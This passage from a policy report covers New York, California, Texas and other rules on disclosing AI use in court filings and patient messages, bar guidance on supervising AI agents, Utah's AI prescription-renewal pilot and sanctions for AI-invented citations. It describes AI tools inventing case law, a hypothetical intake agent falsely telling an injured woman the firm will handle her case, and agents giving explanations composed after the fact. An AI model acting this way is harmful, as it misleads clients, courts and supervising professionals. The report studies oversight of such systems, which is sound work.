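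New York's state courts had similar rules before Part 161. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes a rule from Justice Nancy Bannon that required lawyers and people representing themselves to include a certification with every submission for a motion, hearing or trial. The federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan warned filers that generative AI may produce inaccurate content and reminded them to verify it, but did not ask them to disclose anything.

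Some courts require disclosure only for certain filings. The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require everyone who uses generative AI to review the material for accuracy, but they require disclosure only in *ex parte* filings, which ask a judge to act quickly, often before the other side has had a full chance to respond. The distinction makes sense because an opposing lawyer who looks up the cited cases is one of the best protections against invented ones, and in an *ex parte* application there may be no one to do that.

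Courts abroad also require notices about AI use. Canada's Federal Court asks for a declaration in the first paragraph of a document that contains AI-generated content. The Supreme Court of New South Wales prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, which should contain the witness's own knowledge, and requires each one to include a statement that nobody used AI to generate it.

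### Why New York's courts don't ask

The New York State Unified Court System says that, under Part 161, lawyers and parties "should not be required" to disclose AI use when they submit papers. The policy applies to papers in civil and criminal cases, but not to evidence. Under the optional model rule, a lawyer who signs a paper certifies that they have carefully reviewed it.

Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* reports that the courts' advisory committee considered disclosure unnecessary because the existing duty to review a paper before submitting it plainly covers papers prepared with generative AI. A judge who later becomes suspicious can still ask about AI use; Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation* noted that the proposed policy did not prohibit such questions.

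Lawyers should therefore keep a record of their checks. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) reports that New York's courts issued a guide in October 2026 telling lawyers to verify every citation and to record that they had done so. If a judge asked, a dated list of the cases a lawyer read would be a better answer than a notice that the lawyer had used AI.

The main argument for disclosure is that it helps judges and opponents decide which filings to check. It helps less as more lawyers use AI. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs, 20 of which cite a case invented by AI, and lawyers always disclose their AI use. If they used AI for 100 briefs, one in five of the briefs with a notice would cite an invented case, and the court could find all 20 by checking those 100. If they used AI for 900 briefs, the rate would be one in 45, close to the one in 50 among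 all the briefs, so the notices would barely help the court decide which ones to check.

The second situation is much closer to the present one, because AI is now built into legal databases and word processors. A lawyer may not even know that a search engine's summary came from generative AI, and so could easily break a rule about using AI "in any way" by accident. Honest lawyers may also worry that a notice will make a judge distrust a sound brief, and lawyers who are careless about citations may also fail to file notices.

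Disclosure rules still have one advantage that doesn't depend on how common AI is. Having to sign a separate statement about checking the citations reminds filers to check them just before they file. This could matter most for people without a lawyer, who may not know that chatbots invent cases. New York's model rule provides much of the same benefit by warning filers about hallucinations and treating their signature as a certification of review. But filers see that warning only if they read the judge's rules, whereas they have to notice a separate certificate to complete it.

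Judges in New York can still write their own AI rules, as the New York State Bar Association points out, so some may require lawyers to disclose AI use. A lawyer who files in several courts has to read each judge's rules. Lawyers who also practice in California will soon have to disclose AI use there under SB 574, even for a brief that New York would accept without a disclosure.

### California's notice for patients

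California's AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that it was produced by generative AI, along with clear instructions for reaching a human, according to the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024).

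The California Legislature's *Section § 1339.75* requires the disclaimer at the beginning of a letter or email and at both the start and end of an audio message. In an online chat or video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout.

The law covers a chatbot that explains a blood test result, but not one that books appointments or sends bills. It also doesn't cover AI that a doctor uses without sending its words to the patient, such as software that proposes a diagnosis.

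The largest exception is for a message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed", so a receptionist's review would not qualify. Legislators added this exception during the bill's passage, and it appears in an analysis of the June 2024 version by the Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill.

The exception is reasonable because the disclaimer warns patients that nobody qualified has checked the message, and that warning would be misleading after a real review. A doctor who adopts a draft is also responsible for it, much as if an assistant had prepared it. The exception also encourages clinics to have someone review each message, because they can then leave out a disclaimer that might worry patients.

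California's two medical boards, one for MDs and one for osteopathic physicians, enforce the law against doctors, while clinics and health facilities face the penalties in their own licensing laws. JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* says that the boards expected to set up a way to file complaints on their websites. Complaints may be a poor way to find violations of this law, because a patient who receives an AI-written message without a disclaimer usually can't tell that AI wrote it or whether anyone reviewed it.

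### Texas requires review and notice

Texas passed two laws in 2025 that apply to AI in health care. One of them, Senate Bill 1188, took effect on September 1, 2025. According to the Texas Legislature, it requires practitioners to tell their patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's records. They must also stay within the scope of their license, use AI only in ways that other laws allow, and review all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. According to the Legislature's official bill analysis, the review is meant to ensure that the data are accurate and properly managed.

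The law doesn't prescribe a form for the notice (Texas Medical Association, *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*). Hendershot Cowart, a law firm, advises in *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure in Healthcare* that a doctor may give it orally or in writing. Violations can lead to substantial penalties, according to Texas Medical Liability Trust's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, so a doctor who gives the notice orally would be wise to note it in the chart.

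Texas House Bill 149, in force since January 1, 2026, is a general AI law with a separate disclosure duty for health care. The duty applies when a provider uses an AI system "in relation to" a health care service or treatment, so it covers much more than diagnosis. The provider must tell the patient no later than the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* notes that neither law was specifically about AI in health care, which may explain why the two duties overlap.

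The states' laws give different answers for the same uses:

| Use of AI | California's AB 3030 | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot explains a test result and nobody reviews the message | Disclaimer and contact instructions | Notice, probably under HB 149 |
| AI drafts the same message and a doctor reviews it | No notice | Notice, probably under HB 149 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis to the doctor | Not covered | Notice under SB 1188, and review of AI-created records |
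| An AI scribe drafts a note for the chart | Not covered | Notice, probably under HB 149 |

Texas patients are therefore more likely than California patients to hear that AI played some part in their care, but they may learn less about any particular message. A form that a patient signs at the first visit could satisfy HB 149 without revealing which later messages AI wrote. California's disclaimer is attached to the message itself, so the patient sees it when deciding whether to trust the advice.

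In a 2024 report, the Federation of State Medical Boards also recommended that boards require doctors to be transparent about their use of AI. It said boards should give doctors clear guidelines on what to tell patients, but that these shouldn't create unnecessary paperwork. Separately, it advises doctors to get consent before using an AI tool in a patient's care. The federation doesn't list which uses doctors should disclose, and it doesn't exempt outputs that a doctor has reviewed, so doctors in states with no law on the subject have little more than a general principle to follow.

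### Can review replace notice?

Under the exception in California's AB 3030, human review substitutes for telling the patient that AI was used. The law doesn't define "read and reviewed", set a minimum review time or require a record. A doctor who compares a draft with the patient's chart qualifies, but one who spends five seconds on it before sending it would probably claim the exception too.

Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin writes to ask what to take for a sore knee, and the AI's draft reply recommends ibuprofen. The combination can cause serious bleeding. A doctor who checks the medication list will catch the mistake, but one who only reads the draft may miss it, because ibuprofen is ordinary advice for a sore knee. Either way, the message arrives under the doctor's name with no disclaimer that AI drafted it, so the patient has less reason to check with a pharmacist.

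A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on the review. Suppose a clinic's AI drafts 1,000 messages, 50 of them contain a harmful error, and a disclaimer would lead patients to question one error in ten.

| How the clinic handles the drafts | Errors that nobody catches |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer, no review | 45 |
| No disclaimer, review catches 90% | 5 |
| No disclaimer, review catches 40% | 30 |
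| Disclaimer and a review that catches 40% | 27 |
| No disclaimer, review catches nothing | 50 |

On these numbers, even a mediocre review protects patients better than a disclaimer alone, which supports the legislature's choice. The exception does harm only when the reviewer catches less than a tenth of the errors. A clinic can also do both. Adding a disclaimer prevents three more errors if the review is mediocre, but fewer than one if it is careful. The benefit may be smaller in practice, since an error that a doctor misses is probably hard for a patient to spot too.

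Patients and regulators cannot see which kind of review a message received, and clinicians do miss errors in AI drafts. A state could keep the exception and reduce this problem by requiring clinics to test reviewers with drafts that contain known mistakes, or to record what reviewers change.

Patients may also want to know who wrote a message even if it is accurate. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested how much disclosure affects patients' opinions of a message. More than 1,400 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system rated replies to hypothetical messages about a medication refill, a drug's side effects and a possible cancer on a scan. The researchers varied whether a person or AI had written each reply and whether they attributed it to a person,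 to AI or to no one.

Participants rated the AI-written replies higher than the human ones on a five-point scale, by 0.30 points for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. The AI replies were longer and more detailed. Telling participants that AI rather than a human had written a reply lowered satisfaction by only about 0.1 points, and more than three-quarters were satisfied whatever they were told.

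Fear of upsetting patients is therefore a weak reason to leave out a notice, since disclosure lowered ratings by only about a third as much as the AI's writing raised them. However, the participants were volunteer advisers to one health system and were judging imaginary messages, so people waiting for their own scan results might react more strongly. The ratings also can't show whether a reply was medically correct, since participants might rate a warm, detailed message highly even if it recommended ibuprofen to someone on warfarin.

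A clinic that wants to be open without alarming patients could add one line to its messages, such as "AI drafted this message, and Dr. Shah reviewed it." California doesn't require the line if a doctor has reviewed the message, and in Texas it would tell patients more than a form they signed at their first visit. The line would also give Dr. Shah a small extra reason to read the draft carefully before sending it.

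## Who must supervise AI use, and what changes when a system acts on its own?

In a law firm, managers must set rules for using AI, and lawyers who direct other people's work must make reasonable efforts to see that the work meets professional standards. If an AI agent does the work, a lawyer is still responsible for it. California's guidance prohibits lawyers from letting an agent file court papers on its own, and a proposal before the Florida Bar would keep agents out of depositions, negotiations and any other task that calls for a lawyer's judgment. In medicine, by contrast, a Utah pilot program announced in January 2026 allowed an AI system to renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state's medical licensing board later urged Utah to suspend the program.

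### What managers and supervisors must do

Two of the ABA's Model Rules cover supervision. Under Rule 5.1, partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to maintain measures that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the conduct rules. Anyone who directly supervises another lawyer has a similar duty toward that lawyer's work. Rule 5.3 creates the same duties toward nonlawyers, including paralegals and outside contractors.

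Supervisors must make reasonable efforts, so they aren't responsible for every mistake. A partner is responsible for an associate's violation only if the partner ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm but failed to act. If an associate files a brief that cites an invented case, a partner who had trained the associate, required citation checks and didn't know about the lapse has probably complied with Rule 5.1. Giving everyone a chatbot without instructions probably violates the rule, even if no invented case ever reaches a court.

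The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 says managers should set clear policies on permitted uses of generative AI, and supervisors should make sure lawyers and staff are trained. The State Bar of California's 2026 guidance extends both duties to tools that work "with limited or no real-time human direction" and says firms should repeat the training and update their policies as the tools change. The state's draft comment to rule 5.1 would add AI to the subjects that need internal policies, such as conflicts of interest, deadlines and client funds. Its draft comment to rule 5.3 would require lawyers to instruct and supervise nonlawyer staff on "the use of technology in the provision of legal services".

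Under the California guidance, junior lawyers must not follow a supervisor's instruction to use AI in a way that breaks the rules. Model Rule 5.2 protects a junior lawyer who accepts a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question. It could protect one who accepts that a sample of 60 contract summaries is large enough, but not one who follows an instruction to file an agent's brief unread because the deadline is an hour away.

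A firm that buys an AI tool must also look into the vendor. Under the comments to Rule 5.3, lawyers who use outside services should consider the provider's experience and reputation, the nature of the work and the terms that protect client information. Alabama's bar also treats this as part of competence. Under its Formal Opinion 2026-01, a lawyer who deploys a tool "without basic due diligence" on how it works and what it can get wrong has not met that duty, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

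In a large firm, a committee can do this work. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, objects that a solo lawyer has to do the jobs of the committee, the security team and the general counsel alone. The comments to Model Rule 5.1 accept informal supervision in a small firm of experienced lawyers. But a small firm can't supervise a vendor informally. It has to read the same contract as a large firm, and it has less power to change the terms.

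Morris suggests that individual lawyers in larger firms could reasonably rely on tools the firm has approved unless they see warning signs. Managers would remain responsible for investigating vendors, configuring the tools and monitoring them. Without a division like this, every associate would have to repeat the vendor check.

### Is an AI tool like a junior assistant?

Lawyers often compare AI to a new paralegal or a first-year associate, and the wording of Rule 5.3 gives the comparison some support. According to *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026), the ABA changed the rule's title in 2012 from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance", and the rule's comments now cover services that rely on technology.

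When the Florida Bar was preparing its first opinion on generative AI, its ethics committee had to address whether lawyers must supervise AI under the standard for nonlawyer assistants, according to CLEAR's *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI*. In the resulting Opinion 24-1, the Bar accepted that this standard applies most directly to people but used it as a guide for AI.

Comparing an AI tool to a paralegal is useful because lawyers already know how to supervise paralegals. A good supervisor gives a new paralegal a defined task, explains what the result should look like, checks the first few pieces of work closely and doesn't let the paralegal advise the client. The same steps make sense with an AI tool. The comparison also implies that lawyers can't blame an AI tool for a false statement in a brief they signed, since they couldn't blame a paralegal for one.

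Comparing an AI tool to a paralegal becomes misleading when a lawyer uses the comparison to decide how much to trust the tool. A paralegal who can analyze a difficult indemnity clause will almost certainly copy a date correctly, but an AI tool may get the clause right and the date wrong, so its success on hard work is weaker evidence about easy work. When an instruction is unclear, a paralegal will usually ask about it, while a tool may guess. Correcting a paralegal usually prevents the same mistake next month, but correcting a chatbot may not, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

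The comparison fits agents even less well. Meyers and Adler, of the law firm Akerman, point out that an agent has "no license to lose or judgment to train", yet it can act throughout a project with an independence that the Model Rules don't squarely address. They argue that lawyers now have to supervise a system of delegated decisions rather than a single answer. Speed makes this harder, because a supervisor can look over the fifty documents a paralegal sorted today, but an agent could sort five thousand overnight. If a document is misfiled, the paralegal can explain why. The agent can also produce an explanation, but it may be composed after the fact, so a log of the agent's actions is better evidence.

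Bar bodies differ on what a lawyer is supervising. Oregon applies its version of Rule 5.3 to the company that provides an AI agent and doesn't treat the agent as an assistant. California's ethics committee wrote in a footnote to its guidance that the duty of competence requires lawyers to supervise technological agents. The New York State Bar Association covers nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems together in Guideline 9D.

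Whether the supervision rule or the competence rule applies to an AI agent's work could affect discipline. Rule 5.3 requires reasonable efforts to supervise, so one careless failure may be enough for a violation. A single act of ordinary carelessness does not violate California's competence rule, so a California lawyer who once forgot to check an agent's work might escape discipline for incompetence, though not for breaking another rule, such as confidentiality.

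### Agents that talk to potential clients

In February 2026, Oregon's bar released Formal Opinion 2026-208, an early opinion specifically on AI agents. It addresses whether lawyers may use agents for client intake, the first conversation in which a firm learns who a person is and what they need. The answer was "Yes, qualified", according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026).

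Lawyers must understand how the agent reacts to particular prompts and monitor what it does. The agent must not appear to create an attorney-client relationship, promise services the firm can't deliver or guarantee a result. Disclaimers may reduce some, but not necessarily all, of these risks.

Suppose a woman hurt in a city bus crash describes her injury to a law firm's AI intake agent at 11 p.m., and the agent replies, "We'll take care of this for you." She reasonably thinks she has a lawyer, but the firm never calls back. In Oregon, an injured person generally has 180 days to notify a public body of a claim, so she could lose her case if she waits too long for the firm to act. A disclaimer at the bottom of the screen denying any attorney-client relationship may not undo what the agent told her.

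An intake agent can also gather too much information. If the bus company is already the firm's client, a receptionist would probably stop the conversation on hearing its name, but an agent built to be helpful might go on to collect the woman's medical history and her view of what the case is worth. Under Model Rule 1.18, the firm would have to protect that information and might be unable to represent the bus company in that dispute. The firm could avoid most of this problem by having the agent check for conflicts before asking about the facts.

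Alabama's opinion also permits chatbots, but warns that one could practice law without a license. This could happen, for example, if a chatbot on a firm's website gives specific legal advice, doesn't make clear that it is not a lawyer, and has no lawyer reviewing its replies. The lawyer who deployed it may be responsible under the rules on unauthorized practice, supervision and misconduct. As the National Law Review stresses, the opinion creates no new duties, so a lawyer could have faced the same charges before Alabama published it.

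In both states, the lawyer has to limit what the agent can discuss and test it with awkward questions beforehand, then read the transcripts afterward. Reading them the next morning would give the firm time to call the woman back. Neither state expects a lawyer to read every message before the agent sends it, which would be impossible at 11 p.m., when a firm most wants the agent.

### More independence, more oversight

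California's 2026 guidance has the most detailed published rules for AI agents. The State Bar of California's staff report, *Agenda Item 6.3*, calls the section on agentic AI the most substantive addition to the guidance. The section's main principle is that a lawyer's duty to oversee a system grows with its autonomy.

Before using an agent, the lawyer must understand how independently it works, when it can act without a prompt, what data it can reach and what safeguards prevent errors. Without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer, an agent must not:

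- make substantive legal determinations
- communicate legal advice
- prepare and file pleadings
- otherwise act as the client's representative

The rules are stricter for court work. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and AI agents may not file documents, communicate with the court or make representations on their own. Lawyers must also reassess a system periodically, because vendors update their models, and before giving it a new kind of legal task.

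The State Bar of California also warns that agents can compound hallucinations. If each step has an independent 98% chance of being right and the agent never corrects a mistake, it will complete a ten-step task correctly about 82% of the time (0.98^10) and a twenty-step task about 67% of the time. Real agents sometimes catch their own errors, which would raise these figures, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely. For example, an invented case that enters a research memo in step two may shape every argument that follows.

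The guidance makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". This is hard to apply to an agent, which might make thousands of decisions while working through a client's documents, most of them as minor as which file to open first. A lawyer who approved each one would be doing the job by hand. The guidance refers elsewhere to "meaningful" supervision, which suggests that lawyers need to approve only the decisions that could affect the case.

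### Florida's proposal and New York's guidelines

Florida may prohibit some uses outright. According to Robert, the proposed advisory opinion states that agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Lawyers should also tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program or when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer.

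The proposal's example is an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar. Given broad access, it could assign other agents to review the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify attendees and write agendas. A lawyer who thinks of it as a scheduling tool may not realize it is recording privileged conversations.

The bar's ethics review committee had not yet voted on the proposal by December 5, 2026.

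A ban on depositions is easy to follow because everyone knows when a deposition is happening. It is harder to tell what the wider ban on work that needs a lawyer's judgment covers. Deciding whether an email is privileged takes judgment, for example, but lawyers have used software to flag likely privileged documents for years. The wording would make sense if it let an agent suggest and required a lawyer to decide. A stricter reading would prohibit much of what firms buy agents to do.

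The New York State Bar Association has a separate guideline for AI agents, 9E, titled "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The title identifies these systems by what they are authorized to do. This is a useful test because a firm can more easily find out whether a tool has permission to send email than whether it counts as "agentic". Other guidelines cover the duties of managers (9A), direct supervisors (9B) and junior lawyers (9C), and Guideline 10A covers AI systems that deal with the public. One of the association's stated aims is to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands" (quoted in Katz, 2026, *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*).

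### A discovery response, step by step

Suppose a supermarket sues a freezer manufacturer over a late delivery. It sends the manufacturer written questions and a request for all communications about the delay. The manufacturer's lawyer uses an AI agent that can read email, search the client's documents and log in to the court's filing system. Discovery responses usually go only to the other side, but after an earlier dispute the judge has ordered the manufacturer to file this response with the court too.

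The agent finds the request in the lawyer's inbox and enters the deadline in the calendar. It searches 3,000 of the client's emails, picks 140 to hand over and sets 12 aside as privileged. It then drafts the answers and objections, prepares messages to the client and the supermarket's lawyer, and uploads the response to the filing system.

| Step | California's guidance | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
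| Reads the inbox and enters the deadline | No approval each time, but the lawyer must limit and monitor the agent's access | Florida's proposal warns about broad access |
| Chooses documents and marks some as privileged | A lawyer must supervise and review | Under Florida's proposal, a lawyer must make any decision that calls for legal judgment |
| Drafts answers and objections | A lawyer must review and approve | Oregon and Alabama hold the lawyer responsible for the work product |
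| Sends the response to the client and the other side | A human must review it before client information leaves the firm | Under federal rules, the client signs the answers under oath and the lawyer signs the objections |
| Files the response | A lawyer must review and approve | Opinion 512 requires review before filing, and in New York the signer certifies the paper |

The oath is an older form of human approval that no AI agent can give. The client has to read the answers and swear that they are true. If the agent wrote that the factory learned of the delay in March, but the manager remembers hearing about it in January, the manager can correct the date during this review.

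The most serious mistake could come earlier, though. Suppose the agent searches the emails for the word "delay" and misses one in which a manager wrote, "No chance those units ship before spring." The lawyer reads every answer and all 140 emails, finds nothing wrong and approves the filing. The lawyer has followed the instruction to review before filing, but the supermarket still hasn't received the most important document in the case.

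Checking a random sample of 100 of the 2,848 rejected emails might not help, because it would have only about a 3.5% chance of including that one. Reading the search terms before the agent runs the search would take a few minutes, and an experienced lawyer would probably notice that people describe a delay without using the word "delay". The most valuable approval in this example is therefore at the second step, before the agent has produced anything that looks like a legal document.

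The lawyer should also approve the list of 12 privileged emails and look for others that belong on it. If the agent sends a privileged email to the supermarket, federal rules may let the manufacturer get it back, but the supermarket's lawyer may already have read it. The agent should therefore have no permission to send or file anything, so that a person has to do it.

### Should the rules themselves mention agents?

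In a Daily Journal article, Joe Stephens of the legal services company Steno criticized California's draft comments for not mentioning agentic AI. Stephens considered the omission deliberate and a mistake, and wrote that duties designed for a tool that produces one output at a time don't fit systems that plan and carry out many steps.

Stephens saw two ways to read a duty to verify an agent's output. If the duty covers only the final product, the lawyer may miss an error in the agent's earlier work, such as the poor search in the freezer case. If it covers every step, the lawyer has to redo the work and loses the benefit of the agent. Stephens also asked who counts as the supervising lawyer when an agent runs overnight, and warned that firms would be reluctant to use agents if the bar held partners strictly liable for everything the software did.

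Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require reasonable efforts, so the worry about strict liability is weak. Plausibly, the lawyer who assigned the overnight agent its task supervises it, and the firm's managers are responsible for the policies and controls. The dilemma about verification is harder to resolve. Stephens quoted the March draft, which the committee had already revised. The June wording, "all aspects" of technology use, covers an agent's intermediate steps but doesn't specify which ones lawyers should check.

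Stephens thought regulators might respond by making an exception for agents, so that a thorough check of the final output would be enough. In the freezer case, that exception would protect the lawyer, but the missing email would go undiscovered.

The State Bar replies that its existing rules already "dictate how to use emerging technologies", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*. Morris also prefers general wording, because a separate AI rule would have to define a technology that may soon change. For example, a software update might turn an email program that drafts replies into an agent by letting it send them, and a lawyer shouldn't have to work out whether a different rule now applies.

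In 2024 the New York City bar's ethics committee wanted "guardrails and not hard-and-fast restrictions" that could hold back new developments, as quoted by NY Daily Record (2024). In August 2026, lawyers within the same association took the opposite position and called for a national AI framework, Law360 reported.

Morris offers a compromise that would give lawyers more direction without defining "agent". The comment to rule 5.1 would tell firms to match their controls to a system's independence, access and power to act, much as Morris would match the checking of output to its risk. Reasonable measures might include limits on what the system may do, testing, monitoring, and a lawyer's approval before important filings, advice or messages sent outside the firm.

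This is better than silence or an exception. General wording makes clear that a lawyer is responsible, which few people dispute, but a lawyer setting up an agent also needs to know where to make it stop. To catch the error in the freezer case, Morris's list would still need to require approval of early choices that determine everything the agent does next. The proposal is still open for comment, so the State Bar could add both the list and this requirement before it sends the comments to the court.

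### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Every legal body discussed so far requires an AI agent's work to go through a lawyer before it reaches a court. In medicine, Utah has tested removing the doctor from individual decisions.

Utah's pilot uses a system from Doctronic, a company that offers AI health consultations. The state's office of AI policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company while it tests a product. Under its agreement with Doctronic, a patient who already has a prescription for one of about 190 common drugs can ask the system for a renewal. The system asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The pilot excludes drugs with a high risk of misuse, such as opioid painkillers and ADHD medication.

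Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could renew drugs in that class on its own. Like the sample of contract summaries, this test would reveal frequent mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. A system that made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals would have about a 78% chance of making none in the first 250.

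Doctronic also reported to the state that its treatment plans matched those of human clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This is weaker evidence for the pilot than it looks, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still safe.

Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the program that lets AI renew prescriptions, Axios reported in 2026. The board could not order a suspension itself because it only advises the state's licensing division. The program's legal authority came from a different part of the state government.

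One concern is that an automated renewal could miss a chance to review the treatment. Suppose a 67-year-old man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. The drug can raise his potassium to a dangerous level, especially if his kidneys are getting worse, often without symptoms. He could answer every question honestly and the system could still renew the drug, because only a blood test he hasn't had would reveal the problem. A doctor might refuse to renew it until he had the test. The state could reduce this risk by requiring a recent test result for drugs that need monitoring.

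There is a good case for running such pilots anyway. People run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment or their doctor's office responds slowly, and someone who goes a month without their blood pressure drug faces a real risk too. Many renewals are routine, and busy doctors approve some of them after only a quick look. The fair comparison is with the care patients get now, including the delays. A pilot limited to renewals also starts with a drug and dose that a clinician has already chosen for the patient, which makes it much safer than letting AI start a new treatment. It can give regulators evidence they would otherwise lack, provided that the state compares the harm from wrong renewals with the harm from missed ones.

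Utah's plan reduces review as the system builds a record, while California's guidance requires more oversight as a system becomes more independent. The two approaches are compatible if oversight includes more than approving each decision. After the first 250 renewals, a state could keep checking a random sample, track hospital visits among patients and require a new round of full review whenever the company changes its model, since the original 250 checks would apply only to the earlier version.

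### Should a state license an AI system?

When a system prescribes without a doctor, a medical board may have no licensee to discipline. The Federation of State Medical Boards created its 2026 workgroup on AI while companies were "testing the boundaries" of using AI in diagnosis and prescribing.

The workgroup will write a report with recommendations, model guidelines or both for the state boards. It will study services sold directly to patients, tools built into hospital records and regulatory sandboxes, which are state programs that relax rules for AI companies. It will also look for gaps in regulation where an agent performs tasks that may count as practicing medicine. In its 2024 report, the federation held the physician responsible for using AI, but that approach works only when a physician is involved.

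One proposal is to treat the AI system itself as a practitioner. H.R. 238, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify to prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved, cleared or authorized the system. A state could go further and issue a license with a defined scope, such as renewing blood pressure drugs for adults. The board could then demand error reports, inspect the system's records and suspend the license if patients were harmed.

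The American Medical Association opposes licensing AI to practice medicine. Licenses are designed for people who have trained, passed exams and could lose their careers, a threat that does not make software more careful. Licensing could also weaken accountability if the company and the clinic could both blame the licensed system when something went wrong. And a flaw in a widely used system could affect everyone who uses it on the same day, rather than only one doctor's patients.

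These objections are strong against a license that treats software like a doctor, but weaker against a permit held by the company, which has money and a business to lose. Utah's agreement with Doctronic already resembles such a permit, since it covers a fixed list of drugs, requires early review and lasts for a limited time. A state could answer part of the Utah board's objection by giving its medical board a vote on the terms and the power to suspend the permit, without calling the software a practitioner.

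## What happens to professionals who fail to check?

Lawyers caught filing invented citations usually get a warning, an order to explain, or a fine of a few thousand dollars. Some have been suspended, and at least one case has ended because of a lawyer's false citations. By November 23, 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 decisions worldwide about AI-invented material. In the American decisions, people representing themselves outnumber lawyers. Medical boards can also punish careless use of AI, but tracing a bad clinical decision to an AI tool is much harder than showing that a cited case doesn't exist.

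### Sanctions, discipline and malpractice

A judge can sanction a lawyer for misconduct in a case by imposing a fine, striking a brief or making the lawyer pay the other side's costs. In a separate disciplinary process, the licensing authorities decide whether the lawyer may keep practicing. A client who lost money can also sue for malpractice.

One invented citation could lead to a court fine, bar discipline and a malpractice claim, but the malpractice claim also requires proof that the mistake caused the client a loss. Suppose a judge strikes a tenant's brief because it cites an invented case, and the landlord wins. The lawyer may have to pay for the loss if the tenant had a good defense, but if the landlord would have won anyway, the tenant may recover nothing, even if the judge has fined the lawyer and the bar has suspended them.

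The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline over an injury from a serving cart, and in 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge asked for copies, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty that June. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the judge based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and their misleading statements to the court. He also suggested that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first questioned the citations.

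### What the database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in court. He collects decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

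A decision qualifies only if it discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and he calls this a judgment call.

The total therefore doesn't show how many sanctions were imposed or how many citations were fake. An entry may be a warning over a single wrong quotation. One lawyer's filings, by contrast, contained at least 46 hallucinations, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

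Vaquill counted 1,492 United States cases among the 2,184 in the data it downloaded on October 12, 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Of the 587, 116 had a recorded professional sanction and 158 had a recorded payment of more than a dollar. The median payment, including both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees, was $3,000.

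Most entries don't identify the AI tool. Of the 117 cases involving lawyers that do, roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so banning only ChatGPT would not have prevented all of them.

### From no penalty to a lost case

Some lawyers get no penalty. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California federal court declined to sanction a lawyer whose declaration cited a nonexistent criminal case. The lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, and the judge found the error inadvertent, according to Charlotin.

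Judges can also impose harsher penalties than a fine, as *Johnson v. Dunn* shows. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco, of the federal court in northern Alabama, found that lawyers defending a former head of the state's prisons had filed two motions with invented citations. One lawyer had used ChatGPT to add the citations, and two colleagues whose names were on the motions had not checked them. Manasco removed all three from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to give her order to their other clients and to the judges in their other cases. She thought the number of earlier cases like this one showed that fines and embarrassment were not effective.

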